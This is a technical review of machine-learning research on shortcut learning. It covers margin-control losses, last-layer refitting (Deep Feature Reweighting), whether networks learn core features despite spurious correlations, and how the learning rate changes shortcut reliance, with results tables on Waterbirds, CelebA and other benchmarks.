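In the four-point model, a classifier that ignores the shortcut has equal margins on all examples. Puli and colleagues prove a converse for the noisy version in Theorem 2. If there are fewer coordinates than examples and all training margins are equal, then with probability 1 the classifier puts all its weight on the core feature.

They therefore propose four losses, which they call margin control. Each stops rewarding an example once its margin is large enough:

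- σ-damp replaces the margin m in the cross-entropy with m·(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and T is a constant. The loss is lowest at m = 1.278T and rises again beyond it.
- σ-stitch is ordinary cross-entropy up to a chosen margin, and its mirror image after that.
- Marg-log adds a penalty λ·log(1 + f²), where f is the network's output and λ sets the strength.
- Spectral decoupling adds λ·f². *Gradient Starvation* had already proposed this penalty, for a different reason.

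If the shortcut puts majority examples past the preferred margin, their gradient reverses and pushes the shortcut weight back down. Under cross-entropy, their gradient would only shrink toward zero. In the linear task, all four losses did better than standard training, and a two-layer network trained with them reached 100% test accuracy.

On real data, Puli and colleagues compared them with standard training, *Just Train Twice* and Correct-n-Contrast. The last two methods both use a first network's predictions to train a second. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first number in each cell is for settings chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen using only class labels.

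| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
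| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

All four losses beat standard training on every dataset, and their advantage over the two-network methods is clearest when the groups are unlabelled. The evidence is still fairly thin, because each figure is an average over two runs. In the first comparison, the standard deviation for standard training on CelebA is 9.4 points, about as large as the gain. The new losses also had extra settings to tune, including separate ones for each class.

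It is also unclear whether equal margins cause the gains. Theorem 2 requires fewer coordinates than examples, but these networks have far more weights than examples. In the example with private coordinates, every training margin equals 1, but the classifier still misclassifies new minority points. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins do not determine a unique solution in large models, and they rely on the experiments to show that the losses help there too.

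### Real training stops long before the limit

The max-margin account describes the limit of very long training with small steps. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls as 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the distance between the weight direction and the max-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. The loss may therefore have to become exponentially small before the weight direction is close to its limit.

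Ordinary training often stops far from this point. In Puli and colleagues' CelebA experiments, the standard network with the best worst-group validation accuracy came from the 13th pass through the data. Its loss was about 0.4, which for a single example corresponds to a margin of only 0.7. They conjecture that a large learning rate combined with strong weight decay had kept its margins from growing.

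The theorem's limit on the learning rate can also be restrictive, because it falls as the shortcut gets stronger. In the four-point model with cross-entropy and ρ = 0.05, the limit is about 1.65 when B is 2 but about 0.08 when B is 10, so a commonly used learning rate can exceed it when the shortcut is strong.

Stopping early doesn't protect against the shortcut either. In the four-point model, the classifier can get minority examples wrong early in training, even though the limit is harmless. With private coordinates and few minority points, the limit itself is wrong, so training for longer can't fix it.

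## Does the network learn the core feature even when its predictions follow the shortcut?

Networks often do learn the core feature even when their predictions follow the shortcut, at least the pretrained networks that researchers use most. The last layer of a classifier is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the units below it. A network whose predictions follow the shortcut may therefore contain units that respond to the core feature, but give them too little weight. This possibility is the strongest argument for default training, because the last layer is small and replacing it takes little compute.

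### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on several versions of Waterbirds, starting from ImageNet weights. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
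| Minority share 0.5 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Minority share 0.05 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| No minority examples | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

These networks kept their original last layers. Even the one that misclassified most of its worst group could tell the birds apart once the background no longer conflicted with them. On ordinary images, the network's output was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the four-point model.

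The result was similar when the label was the background and the shortcut was the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. So the usual failure on Waterbirds can occur without a general preference for backgrounds.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

If the last layer is the problem, refitting it should help. Deep Feature Reweighting, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, does this in five steps:

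1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed training data.
2. Discard the last layer. Run held-out examples through the rest of the network, record the outputs of its final units (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50), and rescale each unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep all the held-out examples from the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each other group.
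4. Fit a new linear classifier to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws, and average the resulting weights.

The four-point model shows why the balance matters. When ρ is ½, the best weight for the shortcut is zero, so using the shortcut does not help the new classifier.

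The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so each fit uses only 532 examples for 2,048 weights. This is why the penalty is useful. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The full results, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
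| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Average accuracy falls because these averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is usually right. The leading method in 2022 was group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds. It trains the whole network to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst, so it needs a group label for every training example. Refitting did slightly better than group DRO on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and came within 3 points of it on the other two datasets.

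The refit works better with examples the network has not trained on. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of only 80.7% when they reused training examples, but 89.0% when they removed all the blond men from the network's training data and used them only for the refit. The network had therefore learned usable features for blond men without training on any. Their explanation is that a network's units respond differently to minority examples it has trained on than to new ones, so a classifier fitted to the familiar examples transfers poorly. This fits the earlier account of large networks memorising their exceptions.

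### Does group-robust training learn better features?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used refitting as a measuring instrument. If group DRO teaches a network more about the core feature, its advantage should survive when both networks get a new last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. (The CivilComments figures are not comparable with those above, because this study merged the eight identities into one attribute.)

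| Dataset | Standard training | Standard, refitted | Group DRO | Group DRO, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Refitting the last layer removes most of group DRO's advantage over standard training. On CelebA, the advantage falls from 46.6 points to 1.7. Refitting barely changes the group DRO networks or makes them slightly worse, which suggests that their last layers were already close to the best available.

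Training length made little difference to the features either. On every dataset, about five passes through the data were enough for near-optimal refitted accuracy. Longer training left it roughly constant, even where the network's own worst-group accuracy fell. This seems to conflict with the theory that the core feature emerges late, but these networks did not start from random weights.

The choice of network mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, varying the architecture and the pretraining. Worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly with average accuracy on ordinary test data. ConvNext, a large convolutional network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, the best results reported up to then.

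### How much did training on the skewed data contribute?

Training on Waterbirds taught the network little about the core feature, the bird. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, refitted only its last layer, and got 88.2% worst-group accuracy. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead trained from random weights on the 4,795 Waterbirds images, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, so SGD had learned little about birds that a new last layer could recover.

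CelebA is better evidence for SGD. Refitting a network that had not been pretrained still raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, compared with 73.1% for ImageNet features with no training on CelebA. MultiNLI also shows learning from the skewed data. Refitting BERT, a pretrained language model, gave 37.4% accuracy before training on the task and 73.8% after.

The Dominoes experiments avoid pretraining, and Kirichenko and colleagues added a control. They trained a network only on the handwritten digits in the top half, which are the shortcut, and then refitted its last layer to predict the bottom half. The earlier layers had no training on the core feature, but the network reached 92.5% accuracy when the bottom half was another pair of digits, 92.1% when it was a coat or a dress, and 61.4% when it was a car or a truck. A high refitted accuracy can therefore come from general-purpose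 features that also suit the core task.

With minority shares of 0.01 and 0.05, networks trained on both halves beat this control on all three datasets and nearly matched networks trained on the core feature alone. With no minority examples, the result for cars and trucks was about the same as the control, so these networks had hardly learned the core feature. Shah and colleagues likewise found that their networks ignored the cars and trucks when the digit always predicted the label.

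A five-class version of Colored MNIST shows what happens in between. A small network trained from random weights gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Minority share | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 0.05 | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 0.005 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 77.3 |

A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%, so the main problem with a minority share of 0.05 was in the last layer. With a share of 0.005, the features were also worse, and were only 3 points better than with no exceptions to the correlation.

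These figures measure what a refitted classifier could do with the network's units, given suitable data. They don't describe the model that default training produces, because its last layer may ignore information the units carry. On grey backgrounds, the Waterbirds networks did use what they had learned about birds. But the small network with a minority share of 0.005 got every example in its worst group wrong, although a linear classifier could recover 80.4% of that group's labels from the same units.

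### How fast the core feature appears

*Complexity Matters* studied the timing using data in which both features are functions of bits, with adjustable difficulty. In the simplest case, each feature is a parity, the product of a fixed set of bits that are +1 or −1. The core feature uses c bits, and the shortcut uses s other bits, where s is smaller than c. The XOR model described earlier is essentially the case c = 2 and s = 1.

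For suitable hidden units, the first gradient step on n-bit inputs favours the relevant bits over the irrelevant ones by these amounts:

- core bits: ½ · (ξ(c−1) − ξ(c+1))
- shortcut bits: (½ − ρ) · (ξ(s−1) − ξ(s+1))

Here ξ(k) is a coefficient that shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so each extra bit in a parity weakens its initial signal by a factor of about √n. The minority share changes the shortcut's signal only through the factor ½ − ρ. Complexity therefore has far more influence than correlation on which parity the network learns first.

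Correlation matters more once the network predicts as well as it can from the shortcut. As in the XOR model with a fixed minority share ρ, the gradient for learning the core feature then falls to 4ρ(1 − ρ) times its value without the correlation. This factor is 0.64 when ρ is 0.2 but only 0.04 when ρ is 0.01. The network reaches this stage sooner when the shortcut is simpler, so it spends more of its training with the weaker gradient for the core feature.

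The experiments showed the same pattern. The time needed to learn the core feature changed little until the shortcut was right in about 80% of examples, then rose sharply. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused a delay. With unlimited new data, the networks still learned the core feature perfectly even when minority examples made up 1% of the data. On finite datasets, the delay led to a lasting loss of accuracy.

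The order is less clear for "staircase" functions, which add up products of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. The easy terms help the network find the harder ones, so it learns parts of the core feature and parts of the shortcut at the same time. *Complexity Matters* argues that this is closer to learning on real data.

### Do separate units learn the two features?

In the networks trained on bits, the weights show that nearly all hidden units came to use either core bits or shortcut bits, much as in the XOR simulations. The shortcut units usually remained after the network had learned the core feature. They faded only when the correlation was weak, with a minority share of around 0.4.

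The evidence is weaker for image networks. *Complexity Matters* refitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, and counted the units with large weights each time. On Waterbirds, it found 135 core units and 72 shortcut units, with 6 in common. On CelebA, it found 149 and 134, with 12 in common. Two random selections of the same sizes from 2,048 units would share about 5 and 10 units, respectively. The counts are therefore consistent with separate subnetworks, but also with two classifiers whose large weights fall on units independently of each other.

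In the parity network from the bit experiments, the average last-layer weight on core units was 1.58 times that on shortcut units before refitting. Refitting on balanced data raised the ratio to 57, mostly by shrinking the shortcut weights almost to zero. Refitting on data with the original correlation raised it only to 3.56.

### The held-out data must break the correlation

The main practical objection to Deep Feature Reweighting is that it needs examples in which the shortcut is uninformative, and somebody has to know the shortcut to collect them. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) lists such a group-balanced subset as a requirement of the method. Some later studies seemed to remove this requirement, because refitting also helped when the held-out set was as skewed as the training data.

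Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tried to explain that gain and found that it was mostly absent. They first hypothesized that ordinary training might make unit outputs nearly identical for all examples of a class ("neural collapse"), with the majority dominating the result. Refitting the last layer on examples that had not collapsed might then find a fairer max-margin classifier. Their results supported neither part of this hypothesis. Unit outputs had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual training, and the refitted layer was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

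They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training data and the held-out data, with the amount of data fixed. They compared refitting with an ordinary network trained on both portions together. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. On the standard benchmarks, refitting on equally skewed data without any balancing either made no clear difference or reduced worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to hidden forms of balancing, such as giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong, or using the Waterbirds validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.

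This undermines the claim that refitting is a remedy without drawbacks, but it supports the claim that the network learns the core feature. A refitted network's worst-group accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network trained throughout on data with the held-out set's ratio. Features from skewed data were therefore nearly as useful as features from balanced data. All the networks started from pretrained weights, though, so we can't tell what SGD learned and what came from pretraining.

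Looking only at the last layer can also understate what a network has learned. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. Refitting on units selected from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Does refitted accuracy depend on the learning rate?

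Small changes in training settings hardly affect how well the network learns the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 on Waterbirds, and accuracy after refitting the last layer was 92.9% and 91.9%, respectively. Without random cropping and flipping of the training images, it was 90.9% and 89.5%. Doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 changed it by less than 2 points. A tenfold increase in weight decay reduced the network's own worst-group accuracy to 24.1%, but accuracy after refitting was still 88.0%. These settings seem to affect the last layer far more than the features beneath it. But a threefold change in learning rate is small, most settings were run only once, and Waterbirds is the dataset where pretraining supplies most of the features.

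Izmailov and colleagues kept the initial learning rate at 0.003 for all their standard image models, so their findings about architecture and training length apply to that setting. (The choice of optimiser can also change refitted accuracy, as a later section describes.)

Barsbey and colleagues give a reason to expect larger effects over a wider range. They measured how selectively each unit just below the last layer responds to one class, using test data in which the shortcut is uninformative. In networks trained from scratch on pairs of handwritten digits, both this selectivity and the separation between classes rose with the learning rate. The learning rate therefore changes the features as well as their weighting. The change in features need not raise accuracy after the last layer is refitted, because the new layer can amplify a weak unit if its signal is clear. It would matter most where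 the core feature is barely recoverable, as with the cars and trucks or the rarest exceptions in Colored MNIST.

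## How much does the learning rate change reliance on a shortcut?

Changing only the learning rate can shift a network's unbiased test accuracy by more than 50 percentage points or by almost nothing, depending heavily on the network and the dataset. Barsbey and colleagues found this in what they believe are the first systematic experiments on the question. Higher rates usually reduced reliance on the shortcut.

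### How the experiments worked

Barsbey and colleagues used eight shortcut datasets. Three of them have not come up yet:

- Double MNIST shows two handwritten digits side by side. The dim left digit is the core feature and the brighter right digit is the shortcut.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of ten kinds of object, and the shortcut is the type of image corruption, such as blur.
- The moon-star dataset asks whether a shape is a moon or a star, and the shortcut is the quadrant of the image in which it appears.

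The other five datasets were Colored MNIST, the ten-class MNIST-CIFAR, CelebA, Waterbirds, and parity data like those in *Complexity Matters*. The minority share was 0.025 for Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and usually 0.1 for the other artificial datasets.

Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected networks, a plain convolutional network and three residual networks of increasing size (ResNet18, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet-101). They trained each at a constant learning rate with no weight penalty, usually in batches of 100, until it classified every training example correctly. For CelebA and Waterbirds, they used AdamW to train a Swin Transformer, an image model, starting from ImageNet weights. They raised the learning rate until training diverged or any seed lost more than 25% in test accuracy. Most results are averages over at least three random seeds.

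Training every network to the same endpoint matters because a low learning rate could otherwise look bad only because the network was undertrained. Continuing some runs until the training loss was below 0.00001 hardly changed test accuracy. If a lower rate only made training take longer, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, networks trained to the same endpoint should all rely on the shortcut about equally.

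### From 54 points to almost none

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy (%) across learning rates. The CelebA figures are worst-group accuracy, and the others are unbiased test accuracy.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3 | 85.7 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
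| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9 | 48.2 |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2 | 35.4 |

In the ten-class datasets, one test image in ten is a majority example. If ResNet50 classifies all of those correctly on Double MNIST, its accuracy on minority examples ranges from about 36% to about 95% depending on the learning rate. These learning rates are ordinary and all fall within the range that Shah and colleagues searched, so a claim about how much ResNet50 relies on this shortcut is not stable in the sense defined at the start.

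A large change doesn't always produce a good classifier. On MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet18 improved from 26.2% to 47.5%, which by the same calculation means going from about 18% to 42% of minority examples. It still got most of them wrong. On CelebA, even the best learning rate left worst-group accuracy at 48.2%, slightly below what guessing would achieve with two classes. (Barsbey and colleagues describe gender as the core feature there and hair colour as the shortcut, the reverse of the usual task, so this figure may not be comparable with the other CelebA results.)

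The CelebA comparison also includes some very low learning rates. The lowest is 200 times smaller than the starting rate Sagawa and colleagues used for their language model with the same optimiser, so part of the 7-point range may come from rates that people wouldn't ordinarily use. Barsbey and colleagues report a similar pattern for Waterbirds, but they show only a curve rescaled to its own minimum and maximum, without the accuracy values.

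### A range is not a curve

The lowest and highest accuracies do not show which learning rates produced them. Barsbey and colleagues describe accuracy as generally rising with the learning rate, but the best accuracy need not come at the highest rate. They kept rates that reduced test accuracy by up to 25%, so the lowest value could even come from a rate that was too high.

Small ranges may also be mostly noise. When Barsbey and colleagues compared the learning rate with other training settings, they varied it again for ResNet18 on Colored MNIST. Accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 92.2%, compared with 68.3% to 91.5% the first time. The effect was large both times, but the lowest accuracy changed by 4 points, which is more than the whole range for the fully connected network on the same dataset.

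No single "large" learning rate works for every problem. For ResNet18, the highest rate in the main experiments was 0.1 on Double MNIST and 0.5 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Accuracy collapses when the rate is too high, and the cutoff excludes those rates from the results. The experiments therefore support a claim only about rates that are high but still train well, which a user has to find separately for each problem.

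### Larger networks usually vary more

The next table gives the difference between the highest and lowest unbiased accuracy, in points, for each network that trained on all four ten-class datasets.

| Dataset | Fully connected | Convolutional | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3.4 | 3.3 | 23.2 | 30.7 | 23.6 |
| Double MNIST | 3.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
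| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.1 | 17.2 | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.7 |

Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the learning rate matters more as networks become more expressive. The residual networks vary more across learning rates than the fully connected ones on every dataset. But the trend does not hold among the residual networks, since ResNet18 varies more than the two larger ones on both datasets built from CIFAR photographs.

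Some of these comparisons are also uneven. On MNIST-CIFAR, the fully connected network was trained with a minority share of 0.25 instead of 0.1, because it performed poorly otherwise. Its learning rates differed only tenfold, compared with 250-fold for ResNet18 and twentyfold for ResNet50. The near-zero effect in the first column is therefore weak evidence that fully connected networks are insensitive to learning rate. On the parity data, a much smaller fully connected network varied by 30 points.

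On Double MNIST, accuracy varies more with learning rate for the larger networks because they do worse at their worst rate. All four convolutional and residual networks reached between 94.6% and 96.1% at their best rates, but at their worst rates the two smaller ones reached about 85% and the two larger ones only about 43%. Someone who tested only one low rate would conclude that larger networks rely more on the shortcut, while someone who tested each network at its best rate would find no difference. This complicates the finding of Sagawa and colleagues that larger networks can be more vulnerable to shortcuts, but doesn't overturn it, because on MNIST-CIFAR the two largest networks did worse than ResNet18 even at their best rates.

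### Which parts of the image drive the prediction?

Higher unbiased accuracy suggests that a network uses the core feature more, and Barsbey and colleagues checked this with integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its input pixels. It starts from a baseline image x′ and moves gradually to the real image x, adding up how sensitive the output f is to each pixel along the way:

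attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. A pixel gets a large attribution if moving it from its baseline value to its real value changes the output a lot.

Double MNIST suits this method best because the core feature and the shortcut occupy different pixels. Networks relied more on the dim left digit when trained at high learning rates and more on the bright right digit when trained at low ones. The core digit's share of attribution changed with learning rate in the same way as the units' selectivity for classes, described in the previous section. A second attribution method, DeepLift, gave matching results on CIFAR-10 photographs.

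Attribution maps made during training on Colored MNIST show when the difference arises. At rates of both 0.001 and 0.1, the network relied on colour early on, but at 0.1 it later moved away from it. So a higher rate didn't stop SGD from learning the shortcut first. It changed what happened afterwards, for reasons that the next section takes up. (On this dataset the colour and the digit share the same pixels, so the maps separate them less cleanly.)

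### Other optimisers and schedules

Real training rarely keeps the learning rate constant, so Barsbey and colleagues repeated the Colored MNIST experiment with ResNet18 and cut the rate to a tenth after 1,000 steps. Networks that had started at higher rates still did better. The pattern also held with Adam.

Across all their experiments, unbiased accuracy varied most with learning rate for ResNet50 on Colored MNIST, from 24.2% to 93.1%. This setup used PSGD, an optimiser that adjusts each step using estimates of the loss's curvature, and a schedule that held the rate steady before lowering it. However, the learning rates differed by a factor of 10,000, and the lowest was only 0.000001.

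In another experiment, ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, which dropped to 0.001 after a number of steps that varied between runs. About 1,000 steps at the high rate gave nearly the full benefit of using it throughout. With batches of 100 and 50,000 training images, that is two passes through the data. Comparing two schedules by their final or average rates could therefore miss the effect of a short early period at a high rate.

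### Hidden shortcuts in ordinary datasets

Large learning rates often also improve test accuracy on image datasets where nobody has planted a shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues propose that this is partly because the models rely less on shortcuts already in the data, such as a background that often appears with one kind of object.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNet18 was trained with ten seeds at a high learning rate and ten at a low one. The networks were then compared on test images that more than three quarters of the high-rate networks but fewer than a quarter of the low-rate networks classified correctly. On these images, the low-rate networks relied more on backgrounds, colours and textures, and the high-rate networks relied more on the object's outline. Because the images were selected this way, the result shows how the networks differ where the high-rate ones do better,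 but not how often backgrounds cause errors.

They therefore added two measurements that don't depend on selecting such images. The first was how widely the attribution spreads over the image, on the assumption that outlines concentrate it and backgrounds or textures disperse it. The second was the percentage of attribution that fell on the background, which they separated from the object with a segmentation network. As the learning rate rose, test accuracy improved and reliance on backgrounds and textures fell. The results were similar for ResNet18 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. On CIFAR-100, the main findings also held in a more usual set-up, with AdamW, weight decay, a gradually falling learning rate and a validation set for choosing the final model.

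This is good evidence that the two changes go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. A network that recognises objects better for some other reason would probably also rely more on the object and less on its surroundings. Texture also isn't clearly a shortcut, since fur can be a legitimate way to recognise an animal. A more direct test would swap the backgrounds of test images and measure whether networks trained at high learning rates lose less accuracy.

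### Tuning on the standard benchmarks

An earlier comparison of methods for improving worst-group accuracy also suggested that the learning rate matters. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, including learning rate (0.00001, 0.0001 or 0.001), weight decay and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They found that the methods were most sensitive to the learning rate, since the five best combinations often shared the same one.

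These results show that the learning rate matters, but not that a higher rate is always better. For standard training, the reported averages imply that only 1 of the 20 best combinations across the four datasets used the lowest rate, while 14 used the middle rate. The single best combination on each dataset also used the middle rate.

The pattern was often reversed for methods that already favour the minority, which did better at low learning rates. One such method, which samples training examples so that every group appears equally often, got its best results at the lowest rate in 18 of 20 cases. Group DRO also did best at the lowest rate on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not on the two text datasets. Idrissi and colleagues observe that the sampling method also worked best with strong weight decay and early stopping, and they interpret all three settings, including the low learning rate, as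 limits on the model's effective capacity. This makes sense if the main danger for such methods is that the network memorises the few minority examples it sees repeatedly. A high learning rate that helps standard training could therefore harm these methods.

With the best settings Idrissi and colleagues found, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. This gain can't be attributed to the learning rate alone, because the batch size, weight decay and stopping time also differed. Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings using validation data with group labels. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell by 15.6 points, averaged over the four datasets. A user who doesn't know about the shortcut may therefore not be able to tell which learning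 rate is best.

### Later studies

Other work from 2025 and 2026 reports broadly similar results. Mirzaie and colleagues report that SGD relies less on shortcuts at larger learning rates and smaller batch sizes, with a proof for linear models and experiments on deep networks across several benchmarks. In an earlier version, *On the Role of Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, they describe the effect at "moderately large" rates and report that it does not reduce accuracy. *The Silent Helper*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, also links higher rates and smaller batches to better worst-group accuracy, and finds that better overall generalisation does not fully explain the gain. The two works describe the effect so similarly that they may not be independent confirmations. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Barsbey and colleagues' experiments.

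A different kind of experiment, in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason for caution about how far the result extends. Kwag and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent to study which training examples benefit from a higher learning rate, η. During such training, the loss surface typically becomes more sharply curved until its largest curvature in any direction is about 2/η, the limit at which steps of size η remain stable. At that point they split each run in two, keeping the original rate in one branch and halving it in the other. Both branches started with the same network, data and training history, so any later difference came from the learning rate.

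With squared loss and photographs of cars and trucks, the higher learning rate sped up learning on mislabelled images and on images that Kwag and colleagues had artificially shifted far from the class average. It slowed learning on typical images and on ambiguous ones near the boundary between the classes. With cross-entropy, it sped up learning only on the mislabelled images. With squared loss and images of cats and dogs, it sped up learning mainly on the ambiguous images, until Kwag and colleagues shifted the artificial outliers even further from the class average.

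The experiment doesn't test the claim directly, because these groups are not the majority and minority examples of a shortcut dataset. The cross-entropy result is mildly encouraging, because a network that follows the shortcut treats minority examples much as it would treat mislabelled ones. But the higher learning rate helped some examples at the expense of others, and which ones it helped depended on the data and the loss, so a minority group might not benefit. Kwag and colleagues also found that the trade-off weakened as the number of classes grew. Their tests on unfamiliar data used a single seed.

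As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested how the learning rate affects shortcut reliance in large language models. The nearest evidence comes from Idrissi and colleagues, who trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on MultiNLI and CivilComments. None of the ten best combinations of training settings for standard training on these datasets used the lowest learning rate. But tuning helped little on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy reached 67.6%, compared with the 65.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for their standard network.

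## Why would larger steps weaken a shortcut?

Larger steps probably weaken a shortcut by making the network rely on it too heavily early in training, so that errors on minority examples become large enough to move the network away from the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues attribute this correction to the loss on those examples, while another line of work attributes it to oscillations that only finite steps produce. Puli and colleagues suggest instead that large steps stop the margins from growing. None of these explanations depends on random batches, so each would apply even if every step used the whole training set.

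### Confident errors

Barsbey and colleagues start from the stage when the network has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature, so it gets majority examples right and minority examples wrong. At a high learning rate, the network's weights and outputs then grow quickly. Larger outputs don't change the predicted classes, but they lower the loss on examples the network gets right and raise it on examples it gets wrong. The minority examples therefore come to dominate each update, which Barsbey and colleagues compare to *Learning from Failure*, a method that deliberately gives such examples extra weight.

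Their Proposition 1 makes the argument precise for two classes. Suppose the predictions follow the shortcut, with a margin of α on every majority example and −β on every minority one. Multiply all the outputs by k. As k grows, the cross-entropy losses are:

- log(1 + e^(−αk)) ≈ e^(−αk) for each majority example
- log(1 + e^(βk)) ≈ βk for each minority example

If the batch has M majority and m minority examples, the total minority loss divided by the total majority loss is therefore about

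(m/M) · βk · e^(αk)

This is of order k·e^(αk), as the proposition states. (If the margins vary, the smallest majority margin takes the place of α.)

The next table shows this for a minority share of 0.05, assuming that all outputs have the same size and point in the shortcut's direction. The last column gives the minority's share of the pull on the outputs, with each example weighted by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is its margin.

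| Output size | Minority share of loss | Minority share of pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 18% | 13% |
| 3 | 77% | 51% |
| 5 | 98% | 89% |

The pull moves the weights, and it shifts to the minority later than the loss does. It shifts mainly because the majority's pull fades. Between sizes 1 and 5, the pull of one minority example rises only from 0.73 to 0.99, while that of one majority example falls from 0.27 to 0.007. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the same fading keeps the network from learning the core feature. Confident predictions can therefore help or hurt, and we can't tell which from the proposition alone.

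### Where the learning rate comes in

Proposition 1 is about the size of the outputs and doesn't involve the learning rate. To link the two, Barsbey and colleagues cite earlier empirical findings that weights grow faster at high learning rates.

The four-point model shows one way a large step could matter. With B = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the two groups pull equally in opposite directions on the shortcut when its contribution to the output, Bv, is about 2.9. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first step raises Bv from 0 to 0.045, and later steps gradually bring it to just below 2.9. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises it to 4.5. The minority then accounts for 96% of the loss, and the next step reduces Bv.

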